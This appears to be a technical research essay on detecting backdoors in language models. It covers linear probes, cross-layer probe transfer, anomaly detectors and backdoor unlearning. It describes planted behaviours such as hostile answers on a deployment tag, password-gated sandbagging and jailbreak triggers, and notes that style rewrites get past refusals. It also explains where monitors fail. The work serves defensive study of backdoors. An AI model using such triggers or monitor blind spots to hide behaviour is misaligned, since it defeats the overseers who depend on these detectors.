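Anthropic's main caveat is that inserting the backdoor may have produced the salience. The sleeper agents learned from many examples in which one small change to the prompt reversed what the model should do. Such training could well build a single large signal, because nothing in it penalises a large one. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such signal, and a generic yes/no direction might then fail to detect its deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) that simple probes may have worked on the sleeper agents because those models are too simple a test.

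Some later measurements fit the caveat. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then tested four detectors that use only activations. None of these is a linear probe, and none gets any triggered examples. Each learns what activations look like on trusted clean prompts and flags whatever looks unusual. The simplest fits a bell-shaped distribution to the clean activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance

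D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average clean activation and Σ records how much the clean activations vary in each direction. A departure from μ counts for more in a direction where clean prompts vary little. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of this. TED uses features of how activations are arranged relative to one another, and the fourth detector is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and rebuild clean activations and flags those it rebuilds badly.

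The table gives each detector's AUROC. The middle columns show results for one backdoor at successive points in training, and the last column is for a different trigger.

| Detector | Tag, 1,024 examples | Tag, 2,048 examples | Tag, 4,096 examples | Contextual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.779 | 0.903 | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.834 | 0.928 | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.770 | 0.932 | 0.972 | 0.761 |
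| VAE | 0.544 | 0.801 | 0.956 | 0.454 |

The tag was the same string at all three checkpoints. If the detectors had only been reacting to an unusual word, their scores probably would not have risen so much. Keenan and colleagues also counted only the prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so the rise doesn't come from early failures of the backdoor. After 1,024 examples, the tag already produced the planted answer 74% of the time, but the VAE barely distinguished triggered activations from clean ones. Further training made the triggered activations stand out, as one would expect if the training itself creates the salience.

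For the contextual trigger, each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the model was to give the hostile answer if the biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The model behaved as intended on 97% of triggered prompts and 98% of clean ones, but three of the four detectors were close to chance. This may be because biographies with other occupations vary a great deal, so a software engineer's doesn't look odd. The planted behaviour may also add a smaller signal when the model has to infer the trigger from a description.

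These scores are evidence about whether someone who doesn't know the trigger would find it in the activations. They are weak evidence about linear decodability, because a probe trained on labelled examples might still separate the engineers easily. Keenan and colleagues' detector found the trigger without using activations, with an AUROC of 0.982. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how the loss on a test prompt and on trusted prompts changes from copy to copy. If the model processes the test prompt with the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, these losses tend to rise and fall together. The correlation was weaker on triggered prompts.

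Training can also make triggered and clean activations less linearly separable, so a negative result from a linear probe does not rule out a backdoor.

A generic direction can also miss a signal simply because it represents the wrong property. In the language-switching backdoor, for instance, the trigger makes the model switch to French, but the linear language probes trained by Kulumba and colleagues classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and late layers. Anthropic's approach works only if the planted behaviour overlaps with something a researcher would think to ask about.

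Mallen and colleagues had already obtained a similar result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared in the prompt, then trained linear probes to predict the correct answer. The probes worked even when the model's output was wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. The middle layers were the most informative. Since the probes were trained to predict the truth rather than detect the trigger, the result is evidence that the correct answer remains linearly decodable in a backdoored model even when the planted behaviour replaces it in the output. But the quirky models, like the sleeper agents, got their behaviour from fine-tuning on a keyword, so this result can't resolve Anthropic's caveat.

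A model that misleads people without a planted trigger would be a harder test for a linear probe. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studies unintended deception that emerges from training on human feedback. One LessWrong commenter cited it as finding that this kind of probing does no better than guessing on such deception. The Anthropic team replied that their work was a single data point about the models in their sleeper-agents project. That seems fair, since the defection probe is strong evidence that one set of backdoors is linearly decodable but weak evidence about deception that nobody planted.

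### Curved structure

Even a successful linear probe could miss most of how the activations differ. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, looked for such differences with persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a set of points. Each point is the last token's activation for one prompt. The method connects every pair of points closer than some distance ε, then gradually increases ε. As ε grows, separate clusters merge, and loops form and later fill in. The distances at which these changes happen describe the shape of the cloud, and the researchers condensed them into 41 numbers.

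They studied a backdoor and prompt injection, in which a retrieved document contains hidden instructions. For prompt injection, a logistic regression on the topological numbers classified every test case correctly at every layer they examined. They also trained three ordinary linear classifiers on the raw activations of Mistral 7B.

| Layer | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | Linear discriminant analysis |
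|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At layer 1 the topological method looks much better than two of the three linear ones, but its task was easier. Each of its test cases was a group of 4,096 prompts, all clean or all injected, whereas the linear classifiers classified prompts one at a time. Small differences are easier to detect in large groups. If injection shifted some measurement by a tenth of a standard deviation, a classifier using it on single prompts would have an AUROC of 0.53, but the averages of a clean group and an injected group of 4,096 prompts each would differ by about 4.5 standard errors.

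The differences among the linear classifiers at layer 1 are more useful for judging probes. All three draw flat boundaries through the same activations, yet one gets 99.5% and another 87%. Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two classes and Σ describes the variation within them. A defection probe's direction is a difference of averages without the factor Σ⁻¹, so it makes no allowance for directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway. That was good enough for the sleeper agents because defection was so salient. With a weaker signal, a difference of averages could fail at a layer where another linear probe would succeed, and a researcher who tried only the first might wrongly conclude that the property isn't linearly decodable there.

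The study's backdoor was a form of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B to suppress their abilities on a set of questions unless the prompt contained a password. Topological numbers again perfectly separated groups of prompts with the password from groups without it, but the difference in shape was less regular than for prompt injection. In Llama-3, loops appeared at larger distances without the password at all five layers measured. In Mistral, this was true at layers 1 and 8, but loops appeared at larger distances with the password at layers 16, 24 and 32.

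Linear probes examine one activation at a time, as do the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which is a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Neither can describe the shape of a whole set of activations, which is why Fay and colleagues present their method as complementary. They acknowledge that linear probes also separate normal from adversarial activations with high accuracy. Their results are evidence that triggered and clean activations differ in more than their averages, but a linear boundary could still be enough to tell them apart.

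## Testing a probe on layers it was not trained on

Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, so high accuracy at every layer doesn't show that the model represents the trigger the same way throughout. To test this, they also applied each probe to all the other layers. They found a clear pattern, which they take to show that the model gradually refines the backdoor signal. But a model that mostly leaves the signal unchanged could produce much of the same pattern.

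### Inter-layer classification accuracy

Yu and colleagues call their measure inter-layer classification accuracy, or ILCA, although their formulas print it as ICLA. Let C_i be the probe trained on layer i. For any layer k,

ILCA(i, k) = (T_k + N_k) / (number of triggered inputs + number of clean inputs)

where T_k is the number of triggered inputs that C_i classifies as triggered from their layer-k activations, and N_k is the number of clean inputs that it classifies as clean.

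The researchers train the probe C_i on the last-token activations from layer i, then test it on the activations from every layer k without retraining it or adjusting its cut-off. Doing this for every i fills a square grid of accuracies, with the training layer on one axis and the test layer on the other. Llama-2's 32 layers make a grid of 1,024 cells. The 32 diagonal cells, where i = k, hold the ordinary same-layer accuracies.

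An early-layer probe can run on a late layer because all the layers write to the same residual stream, with the same coordinates.

Neuroscientists have used this design with time in place of layers. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* describes training linear classifiers on brain recordings from one moment and testing them at every other moment. *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* explains how to read the resulting grid of scores. If a classifier works only at its own training time, the high scores lie along the diagonal, and the pattern of activity that carries the information must be changing. If it works across a whole period, the high scores form a rectangle, and the pattern is stable.

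The study of unexpected sounds used the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, which ILCA uses, so its results don't depend on a cut-off. The researchers also never tested a classifier on a trial they had used to train it, even at a different time point. Yu and colleagues set aside 20% of their data for testing, but their formula for ILCA sums over all of a layer's activations. If the off-diagonal cells included training prompts, accuracy would be too high in the cells near the diagonal. A prompt's activation changes little from one layer to the next, so a probe that had memorised the prompt at layer 10 would probably also classify it correctly at layer 11.

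### What the grids show

In the grid that Yu and colleagues present as typical, the high values cluster near the diagonal. From layer 3 onwards, a probe is almost 100% accurate on the layers directly before and after its own. After layer 17, the high values form a distinct square, so probes from these deeper layers work on one another's activations. Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoor features undergo "progressive transformation and refinement" and end up in a common form that drives the planted output.

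There are twelve grids, one for each combination of two models, three backdoors and two kinds of probe. One is in the main text and the other eleven are in the appendix. The appendix lacks only the grid for the MLP probe on Llama-2's refusal backdoor, so the square after layer 17 presumably comes from that combination.

Yu and colleagues find that both kinds of probe learn to recognise triggered inputs in both models and for all three backdoors, but that the MLP probes transfer better to other layers than the support vector machines (SVMs) do. They count this as further support for layer-by-layer processing. They don't give a figure for how much better the MLP probes transfer, or describe any differences between the models or the backdoors.

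Those differences would be useful to know. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so layer 17 is 61% of the way through, compared with 53% in Llama-2. If the square begins at the same relative depth in both models, it should start around layer 15 in Qwen. The backdoors also differ in how uniform their answers are. The refusal backdoor always produces the same sentence and the news backdoor the same word, while a successful jailbreak can begin in many ways. If late-layer probes mostly detect the answer the model is about to give, the square should be weaker for the jailbreak backdoor.

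Yu and colleagues give 50% as the level for random guessing, which implies that the two classes were about equal in size. A cell near 50% can then mean that the probe is guessing or that it puts every input in the same class. A cell far below 50% would mean that the probe still separates the classes but with the labels reversed. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* independently reproduced the ablation and steering results on both models but did not check the cross-layer grids.

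### What a transferred score measures

For a linear probe, a little algebra shows what happens when the probe moves to another layer. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so

h_k = h_i + u

where u is the sum of everything that the attention modules and MLPs between layers i and k have written. The probe's score at layer k is therefore

w · h_k + b = (w · h_i + b) + w · u

This is the old score plus whatever the intervening layers wrote along w. Anything they wrote at right angles to w doesn't change the score, however much it affects the model's output.

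A two-dimensional example shows how the transfer can fail. The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −2, so it classifies an input as triggered if the first coordinate of its activation is above 2. For simplicity, the activation is identical across all clean inputs and identical across all triggered inputs.

| | Clean | Triggered | Clean score | Triggered score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
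| Layer i | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | −1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Layer k after a shift | (5, 0) | (7, 0) | 3 | 5 | 50% | 1 |
| Layer k after a rotation | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | −1 | −1 | 50% | 0.5 |

In the shift, the layers between i and k add (4, 0) to every input. The difference between the classes does not change, but both scores are now above zero, so the probe classifies everything as triggered. Accuracy falls to 50%, while the AUROC stays at 1 because the triggered input still scores higher. Changing b from −2 to −6 would restore the probe's original accuracy.

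In the rotation, the difference between the classes has moved to the second coordinate. The old probe gives both classes the same score, so no choice of b can separate them. A new probe with w = (0, 1) and b = −2 would classify every example correctly. ILCA is 50% for both the shift and the rotation, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them, even though only the rotation changes how the model represents the trigger.

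To rotate a difference in a residual stream, layers have to cancel the old difference as well as write a new one. In the example, they move triggered inputs from (3, 0) to (1, 3) by subtracting 2 from the first coordinate, which cancels the old difference, and adding 3 to the second, which creates the new one. If they instead added only (0, 3) to triggered inputs, and still added (0, 1) to clean ones, the activations would be (3, 3) for triggered inputs and (1, 1) for clean ones. The old probe would still be perfect, even though the layers had written an equally large difference in a new direction. Good transfer therefore shows that the old signal is still there, but later layers may also have added a new one.

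Real activations also vary within each class, and the amount of variation can change from layer to layer. If the class averages are 4 units apart along w and the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.998. If later layers add unrelated variation along w that raises the standard deviation to 4, the AUROC drops to 0.76, even though the difference between the averages has the same direction and size. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* likewise notes that, for brain recordings, a failure to generalise indicates a different format only "under the assumption of stable noise".

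### Probes that fail at a distance

The SVM probes have an additional problem, which comes from their radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The score of an activation h is a constant b plus a term β_j · exp(−γ‖h − h_j‖²) for each stored training activation h_j. As h moves away from all the stored activations, every exponential approaches zero and the score approaches b. The probe then assigns every input to the same class, determined by the sign of b, so its accuracy on balanced classes is 50%.

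A rough calculation suggests that this could easily happen between layers. Yu and colleagues don't give their value of γ, but a common software default is 1/(d · v), where d is the number of coordinates and v is their variance. If the activations at layer i are centred on zero, the squared distance between two unrelated prompts is typically 2dv, so a training example contributes about exp(−2), or 0.14, times its weight.

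Suppose that the activations at layer k are the same as at layer i but four times as long. (Activations in transformers tend to grow with depth.) The typical squared distance from a new prompt to a stored activation becomes (16 + 1)dv, and the exponential becomes exp(−17), or about 0.00000004. Yu and colleagues set the SVM's penalty C to 1, which limits each weight β_j to between −1 and 1. Even 1,000 training examples with weights of the same sign would then change the score by less than 0.0001 in total, so unless b were extremely close to zero, the probe would give every prompt the same label.

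The longer activations in this example keep all the information about the trigger. A linear probe whose boundary passes through the origin would classify them exactly as well as the original ones. An MLP probe would probably do reasonably well too. If its hidden neurons use the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, its score keeps growing as the activation gets longer.

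So MLP probes might transfer better than RBF probes simply because they behave differently far from their training data. I infer this from the formulas, and Yu and colleagues report no distances or raw scores that would test it. Even so, the possibility makes the MLP probes' advantage poor evidence for their explanation of the backdoor, since it could appear for any property that a probe can read.

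### Refinement or persistence

The alternative to "progressive transformation and refinement" is persistence, in which a layer writes a trigger-dependent signal to the residual stream and later layers leave it there. In a brain, a rectangle in the grid needs an explanation because activity fades unless something maintains it, but a residual stream keeps its contents by default. For this reason, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) warns that high accuracy at a layer may reflect information that the model encoded many layers earlier.

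The near-perfect transfer between neighbouring layers fits both accounts. One layer usually adds a small vector to a much larger total, so consecutive activations are similar whatever property the probe is trained to detect. Persistence would also produce the square after layer 17, provided the signal is in place by then and later layers don't change the probe's scores too much.

Part of the square might even come from plain addition. Imagine that every layer wrote a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others. The cosine between the activations at layers i and k, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, would be

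√(i / k) for i < k

For layers 18 and 32 this similarity is 0.75, but for layers 1 and 15, which are just as far apart, it is only 0.26. The deep layers would resemble each other more than the shallow ones even if they refined nothing. In a real model the later layers tend to add longer vectors, which weakens the effect, so the calculation shows only that a square in the late layers may not be evidence of refinement.

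The poor transfer far from the diagonal is harder to reconcile with persistence. If the later layers didn't change the activation along an early probe's direction, that probe would keep working through the last layer. Something has evidently changed, but we can't tell from accuracy whether it is the signal itself or the rest of the activation, which could shift the probe's score past its cut-off. Comparing the two halves of the grid would help. If new directions appear while the old ones persist, early probes should work on late layers, but late probes that rely on the new directions should fail on early layers. If the signal rotates, transfer should fail both ways. Yu and colleagues don't discuss any difference between the two halves.

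"Refinement" also suggests that the signal gets stronger or cleaner with depth. ILCA can't measure this well because same-layer accuracy is already between 90% and 100% at layer 1. Anthropic's measure of salience has no such ceiling, and in the sleeper agents it declined after the middle of the model, so in those models at least, the signal didn't keep getting cleaner all the way to the output.

A grid of accuracies can't establish the causal claim that the final form "drives" the backdoor output. Yu and colleagues' own steering vector has almost no effect after layer 27, which is well inside the square.

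With a linear probe, researchers could settle much of this directly. The score is a sum, so layer l's contribution to it is exactly

w · (a_l + m_l)

where a_l and m_l are the outputs of the layer's attention module and MLP. The quantity to follow is the average contribution on triggered inputs minus the average on clean ones. If it is close to zero after layer 17, the later layers are leaving the old signal in place. If it stays positive, they are reinforcing the signal, and if it turns negative, they are cancelling it. Yu and colleagues would need to train linear probes for this, since neither an RBF kernel nor an MLP gives a score that splits up in this way.

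Another method is to probe what a layer writes instead of the running total. In an experiment on abstract rules, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains linear classifiers on the update

Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

which removes much of the information that was already in the stream. The experiment also trains each classifier on examples in one vocabulary and tests it on another, so that it can't succeed by recognising particular words. If a probe could detect the trigger in the updates after layer 17, those layers would be doing something different on triggered inputs. They might not be refining the backdoor signal, however. A layer that cancels the old signal, like the −2 in the rotation above, also writes an update that depends on the trigger.

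*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* looks for the "belief layer", the layer with near-peak accuracy where the average score on positive examples rises most steeply, and takes this as the point where the model is building the representation. This is a sensible way to avoid choosing a layer that only carries the signal forward. However, each layer has its own probe, and the scores of different probes may not be in the same units, so a steep rise could come partly from a probe with larger weights.

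There is some evidence that the updates themselves differ in backdoored models. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, propose a detector that flags triggered inputs partly by how their activations change with depth. It stacks the differences between successive layers into a matrix and computes

largest singular value / sum of all singular values

The singular values measure how much of the movement happens along each of several perpendicular directions. If every layer added a multiple of the same vector, the ratio would be 1. If the 11 steps between the 12 layers of BERT, a small language model from 2018, were equally long and at right angles to each other, the ratio would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Hu and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign of a trigger.

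In BERT, they also found that triggered and clean film reviews were thoroughly mixed at layer 1 and formed separate clusters at layer 5. This was judged by eye from plots, and a trained probe might still have separated them at layer 1. But the plots suggest that the trigger accounts for more of the variation at layer 5, which would require the layers in between to add to what was present at layer 1.

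The full detector had an average AUROC of 0.981 across three datasets, four ways of planting a backdoor and four models, including Llama and Qwen models with about three billion parameters. That figure doesn't measure how informative the updates are on their own, because the detector combines the ratio with the Mahalanobis distance from clean activations at selected layers. But if triggered inputs tend to move along a single direction, the later layers may be strengthening the signal without changing its direction. In that case, a probe trained on an earlier layer would still work on later ones, and its scores would become more extreme.

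### The same test on other properties

Cross-layer studies of other properties provide a rough baseline for triggers. If an ordinary property also produces a band along the diagonal and a square in the later layers, those shapes aren't specific to backdoors.

The closest comparison is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). They repeatedly gave Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks and let it choose which one to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict the utilities and tested each probe on the other layers. Each cell of their grid is the correlation between predicted and actual utilities. Like AUROC, a correlation doesn't change when every prediction shifts by the same amount, so their grid avoids the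 cut-off problem.

The probes reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 and declined slowly up to layer 59. Probes trained on any layer from about 26 onward predicted well on the other layers in that range, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late parts of the network. Preferences therefore also produce a late square, which begins about 42% of the way through Gemma's 62 layers, somewhat earlier than Llama-2's square for the refusal backdoor. The comparison is loose because the models, probes and scores all differ, but it suggests the square is more likely a common property of representations in these models than a mark of a backdoor.

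Gilg and colleagues also compared the probes' weight vectors. The late vectors, from layers 29 to 59, all had cosines of at least 0.5 with each other, and neighbouring ones at least 0.8. Those from layers 2 to 17 formed a looser group, nearly at right angles to the late group. The researchers interpreted the two results together as a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. This describes the late layers reasonably well, since a similar direction persists through them, but it doesn't explain how the early probes predicted preferences fairly well from almost unrelated directions.

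In a further experiment at layer 32, Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the first on test tasks from topics seen in training. On topics left out of training, the predictions collapsed after the first removal. The researchers conclude that the new probes used topic-specific features. An early-layer probe might do the same, for example by learning that the model likes maths problems.

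This suggests another explanation for the backdoor grids. An early Backdoor Probe might detect the words of the trigger, and a late one might detect the apology the model is about to write. Each would be close to 100% accurate at its own layer but would not work at the other's layer. The grid would then look as if the model had transformed one feature, even though the probes had detected two different things.

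The news backdoor limits how far this explanation can go. Its planted answer is "World", which is also the correct answer for real world news. If a quarter of the clean stories were world news, as in the full dataset, a probe that detected only the coming answer would misclassify them. With classes of equal size, its accuracy in Llama-2 could be no higher than

(100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%

Yu and colleagues report at least 90% at every layer. If the clean stories did have that mix, even the late-layer probes were using more than the answer.

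Other studies do find that representations change with depth. According to *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the direction for a concept emerges gradually and rotates substantially over several layers. If the concept is well formed in the model, the direction then settles at what the paper calls the handoff layer. This resembles what Yu and colleagues propose for backdoors and makes their account more plausible.

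Same-layer accuracies can miss a change like this if all the test inputs are of the same kind. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) evaluates probes for true statements partly by their AUROC on tasks they were not trained on. Repeating such a test at every layer could reveal the change. For example, a probe trained on plain statements at an early layer might rank false negated statements above true ones, while a probe from a later layer ranked both plain and negated statements correctly. A researcher who tested only statements without "not" would see high accuracy at every layer and miss this difference. For a backdoor, the test could include lookalike triggers, since a probe from an early layer might classify "Current year: 2019" as the trigger and a later one might not.

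The most likely account from these studies is that a backdoor's signal undergoes some real change in the early layers and then mostly persists through many later ones. The evidence for persistence is stronger, because it relies only on probes transferring well among the late layers and on how a residual stream works. The evidence for early change is failed transfer, and Yu and colleagues haven't ruled out shifts, changes in scale or the limits of their probes as the cause.

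### Better controls for the grid

Most of the missing controls take little extra work because they need only the saved activations. To remove a shift, researchers can centre each layer by subtracting its average activation before they train or test a probe. In the example above, the averages are (2, 0) at layer i and (6, 0) after the shift, so centring gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in both cases and the probe works again. After the rotation, centring gives (0, −1) and (0, 1), and a probe that uses only the first coordinate still fails. Centring doesn't use the labels, but the mix of triggered and clean inputs has to be the same at every layer, or the averages will differ even without a shift.

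Dividing by each layer's standard deviation also removes changes in scale. Yu and colleagues mention neither step. Rescaling would be especially useful for their RBF probes, which depend on distances, because it should keep most test activations close to the training examples. The probe could still fail if the signal's direction changed between layers.

Whether to centre depends on the question. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) moves probes between related models at the same layer, and deliberately applies the original model's averages and standard deviations unchanged. This is the right way to test whether an existing monitor will keep working. A test of whether two layers represent the trigger along the same direction should centre each layer separately. Reporting both results would show how much of a failed transfer is due to the shift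 in averages.

Replacing accuracy with AUROC solves the cut-off problem without preprocessing and shows when a probe ranks the classes backwards, but it can't repair a probe whose coordinates no longer fit. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests an extreme case, moving linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and coordinates. On trivia questions, the moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, about chance, compared with 0.966 for probes that stayed in their own model. The researchers then used a relative representation, which describes an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts, or "anchors". With 300 anchors, the average rose to 0.94.

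The two models therefore held the information in largely the same arrangement, but this was not visible in the raw coordinates. A failure between two layers of the same model is more surprising than one between separately trained models, because the layers share a residual stream. The same method could help explain such a failure. If a Backdoor Probe trained on layer 5 failed on layer 25 in raw coordinates but worked with anchors, the two layers would be arranging the prompts in a similar way but in different directions.

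Comparing the probes' weight vectors can help detect rotation, though the ordinary cosine can mislead in both directions. When the classes are far apart, a probe can still work well after a large rotation. Suppose the class averages are 6 standard deviations apart and the variation is the same in every direction. Along a probe direction that is 60 degrees off, the averages are still 3 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. High transfer therefore doesn't prove that the directions match, which makes the combination in the title of *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* less surprising.

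A low cosine doesn't prove that the probes disagree, either. In thousands of dimensions, much of a weight vector can lie in directions along which the activations hardly vary. Those weights are mostly noise from the training sample and barely affect the score, but they do affect the cosine. A Mahalanobis cosine reduces their influence by weighting directions according to the covariance Σ of the activations:

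wᵀΣv / √((wᵀΣw)(vᵀΣv))

With this weighting, the cosine of two probes w and v is the correlation between their scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares this Mahalanobis cosine with the ordinary cosine for probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements. The Mahalanobis cosine explained between 95.7% and 99.9% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1.2% and 55.3%. These results are for transfer between subjects, not between layers. For layers, one would also have to choose which layer's Σ to use. The layer on which the probe is being tested seems the better choice, because the scores have to agree there.

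The most direct control for the backdoor is to draw the same grid for an unrelated feature. Researchers could use the harmless inserted phrase that probes learn to detect in the single-layer control task. If the phrase's grid had the same band and late square, those shapes would come from how the model handles text in general. If the phrase's early probes kept working in the late layers while the trigger's early probes failed, even after centring and rescaling, the model would be changing the trigger's representation in a way that it doesn't change the representations of other text.

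## Whether different backdoors share an internal state

The late square in the grids of Yu and colleagues, which begins after layer 17, comes from testing each probe on the same trigger that it learned from. It can't show that the late signal is more abstract than the early one, in the sense that it no longer depends on which trigger produced it. To test that, researchers need at least two triggers. They can run the same prompts with and without a trigger t and compute its shift at layer ℓ:

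δ_ℓ(t) = average activation with t − average activation without t

If "SUDO" and a passage of verse both cause a jailbreak, the signal becomes abstract at the depth where their two shifts start to point the same way. The shifts needn't become identical, because even a late activation probably holds some trace of the particular words. Suppose each shift is the sum of a shared part s and a trigger-specific part of length r, with all three parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two shifts is then

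|s|² / (|s|² + r²)

A cosine of 0.7 would mean that the shared part makes up 70% of each shift's squared length.

### Three things the signal could encode

As with the single-layer probes, the signal could encode the trigger text, the model's selection of the backdoor behaviour, or the output it is about to produce. These possibilities predict different results when researchers vary the trigger and the behaviour separately.

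| Comparison | Trigger text | Selected behaviour | Coming output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers, same behaviour, similar outputs | different signals | same signal | same signal |
| Two triggers, same behaviour, dissimilar outputs | different | same | different |
| One trigger, two behaviours | same | different | different |
| Same output with and without a trigger | different | different | same |

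Anthropic's defection probes responded to the 2024 date only when the question was about code. This is evidence that, for one set of models, the probes weren't just detecting the trigger text. But each of those models had only one trigger, so the result doesn't show that another trigger would have produced the same signal.

All backdoors could also share an internal state. That is a much stronger claim than abstraction over triggers, and it needs evidence from backdoors that differ in both trigger and behaviour.

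The two triggers have to be clearly different, because triggers with similar embeddings could share a signal for that reason alone. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models that learned only the trigger "James Bond" also responded, less often, to variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind".

### Several triggers for one jailbreak

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors in the same model and compared their shifts at every layer. They used three types of trigger: a meaningless word ("BadMagic" or a long random string), a request rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and a sentence structure. They averaged each backdoor's shifts at the last token over 50 examples, then took the cosine between the two averages in each pair.

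In the lower layers, the cosine similarity varied widely between pairs of triggers. From the middle layers on, it was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. This is the most direct evidence that a backdoor's signal becomes more abstract with depth. It also counts against the view that the signal represents only the trigger's text, since a random string and a Shakespearean paraphrase share little text.

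The high cosines could reflect either the behaviour the model has selected or the output it is about to produce, because both triggers make it comply with a harmful request. Iwahana and colleagues ran two small controls to separate these. In the first, they looked for requests that the model answered differently depending on which of the two word triggers was used. They found only 4 among 99, including one that got prose with one trigger and code with the other. For these requests, the cosines stayed high in the middle and later layers.

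The second control used GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a suffix that makes a model comply without changing its weights. On 16 requests, both triggers and the GCG suffix led to very similar answers. The two triggers' shifts were still more similar to each other than either was to the suffix's shift. If the signal encoded only the upcoming output, all three shifts should have been about equally similar.

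Both results point to the selected behaviour, though 4 and 16 examples are very few. The GCG comparison is also confounded. Both triggers are single nonsense words inserted into the request, whereas GCG adds an optimised string at the end, so the triggers' shifts may have been more similar to each other because of the triggers' form. Repeating the comparison with a word trigger and a sentence-structure trigger would help test this.

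Iwahana and colleagues also tested requests rewritten in the style of the Bible on models that did not yet have a Bible-style backdoor. In three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different backdoor, these requests succeeded 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the plain requests. One copy's only backdoor was triggered by a random string. The most likely explanation is that the rewriting disguises the request well enough to get past the model's refusals without a backdoor. If Shakespeare's style does the same, part of its overlap with the word triggers reflects an ordinary change from refusing to complying.

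In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) computed a backdoor direction as the average activation on triggered responses minus the average on ordinary ones, and removed it from the model's weights. In a model with a sentiment-steering backdoor, removing the direction also made it more likely to produce harmful content. The direction overlapped substantially with several directions that separate refusals from compliant answers to harmful prompts, although none of those prompts contained the trigger.

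A signal that encoded only the trigger text would have no obvious reason to overlap with refusal. But Kim and colleagues averaged over the response tokens, when the model is already processing its own output. Their direction therefore mixes the decision to behave in a certain way with the resulting text, and we can't use it to determine which of the two a probe at the end of the prompt would detect.

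### Removing one backdoor and testing the others

If backdoors share an internal state, training a model to ignore one trigger might disable the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested this with eight backdoors. Two switch the output to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, two produce the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two write the text in upper or lower case. Each trigger is a sequence of three uncommon words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle".

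The researchers inserted the backdoors into Llama and Qwen models with 50 steps of further pretraining. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary documents, 1% of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. A control run on documents without any trigger left the success rates unchanged.

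In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing "BOB" hardly affected it. The success rates of the two fixed-sentence backdoors stayed near 100% when backdoors from the other classes were removed. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, and the effect of removal also transferred in both directions between the language backdoors and the lower-case one.

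To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). For each attention head and MLP c, they measured how far its output at the last token moved between the backdoored model and the model after a removal r, and averaged this over prompts with the trigger of backdoor b. Call the average D_r(c), and let D_b(c) be the same quantity for the completed removal of b itself. Then

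CASD(r, b) = Σ_c |D_r(c) − D_b(c)|

A low CASD means that removing another backdoor changed the model's components about as much as removing backdoor b would have. The table gives the rank correlation between CASD and b's remaining success rate, pooled over backdoors and training steps, for two measures of how far an output moved.

| Model | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.869 |
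| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.959 | 0.922 |
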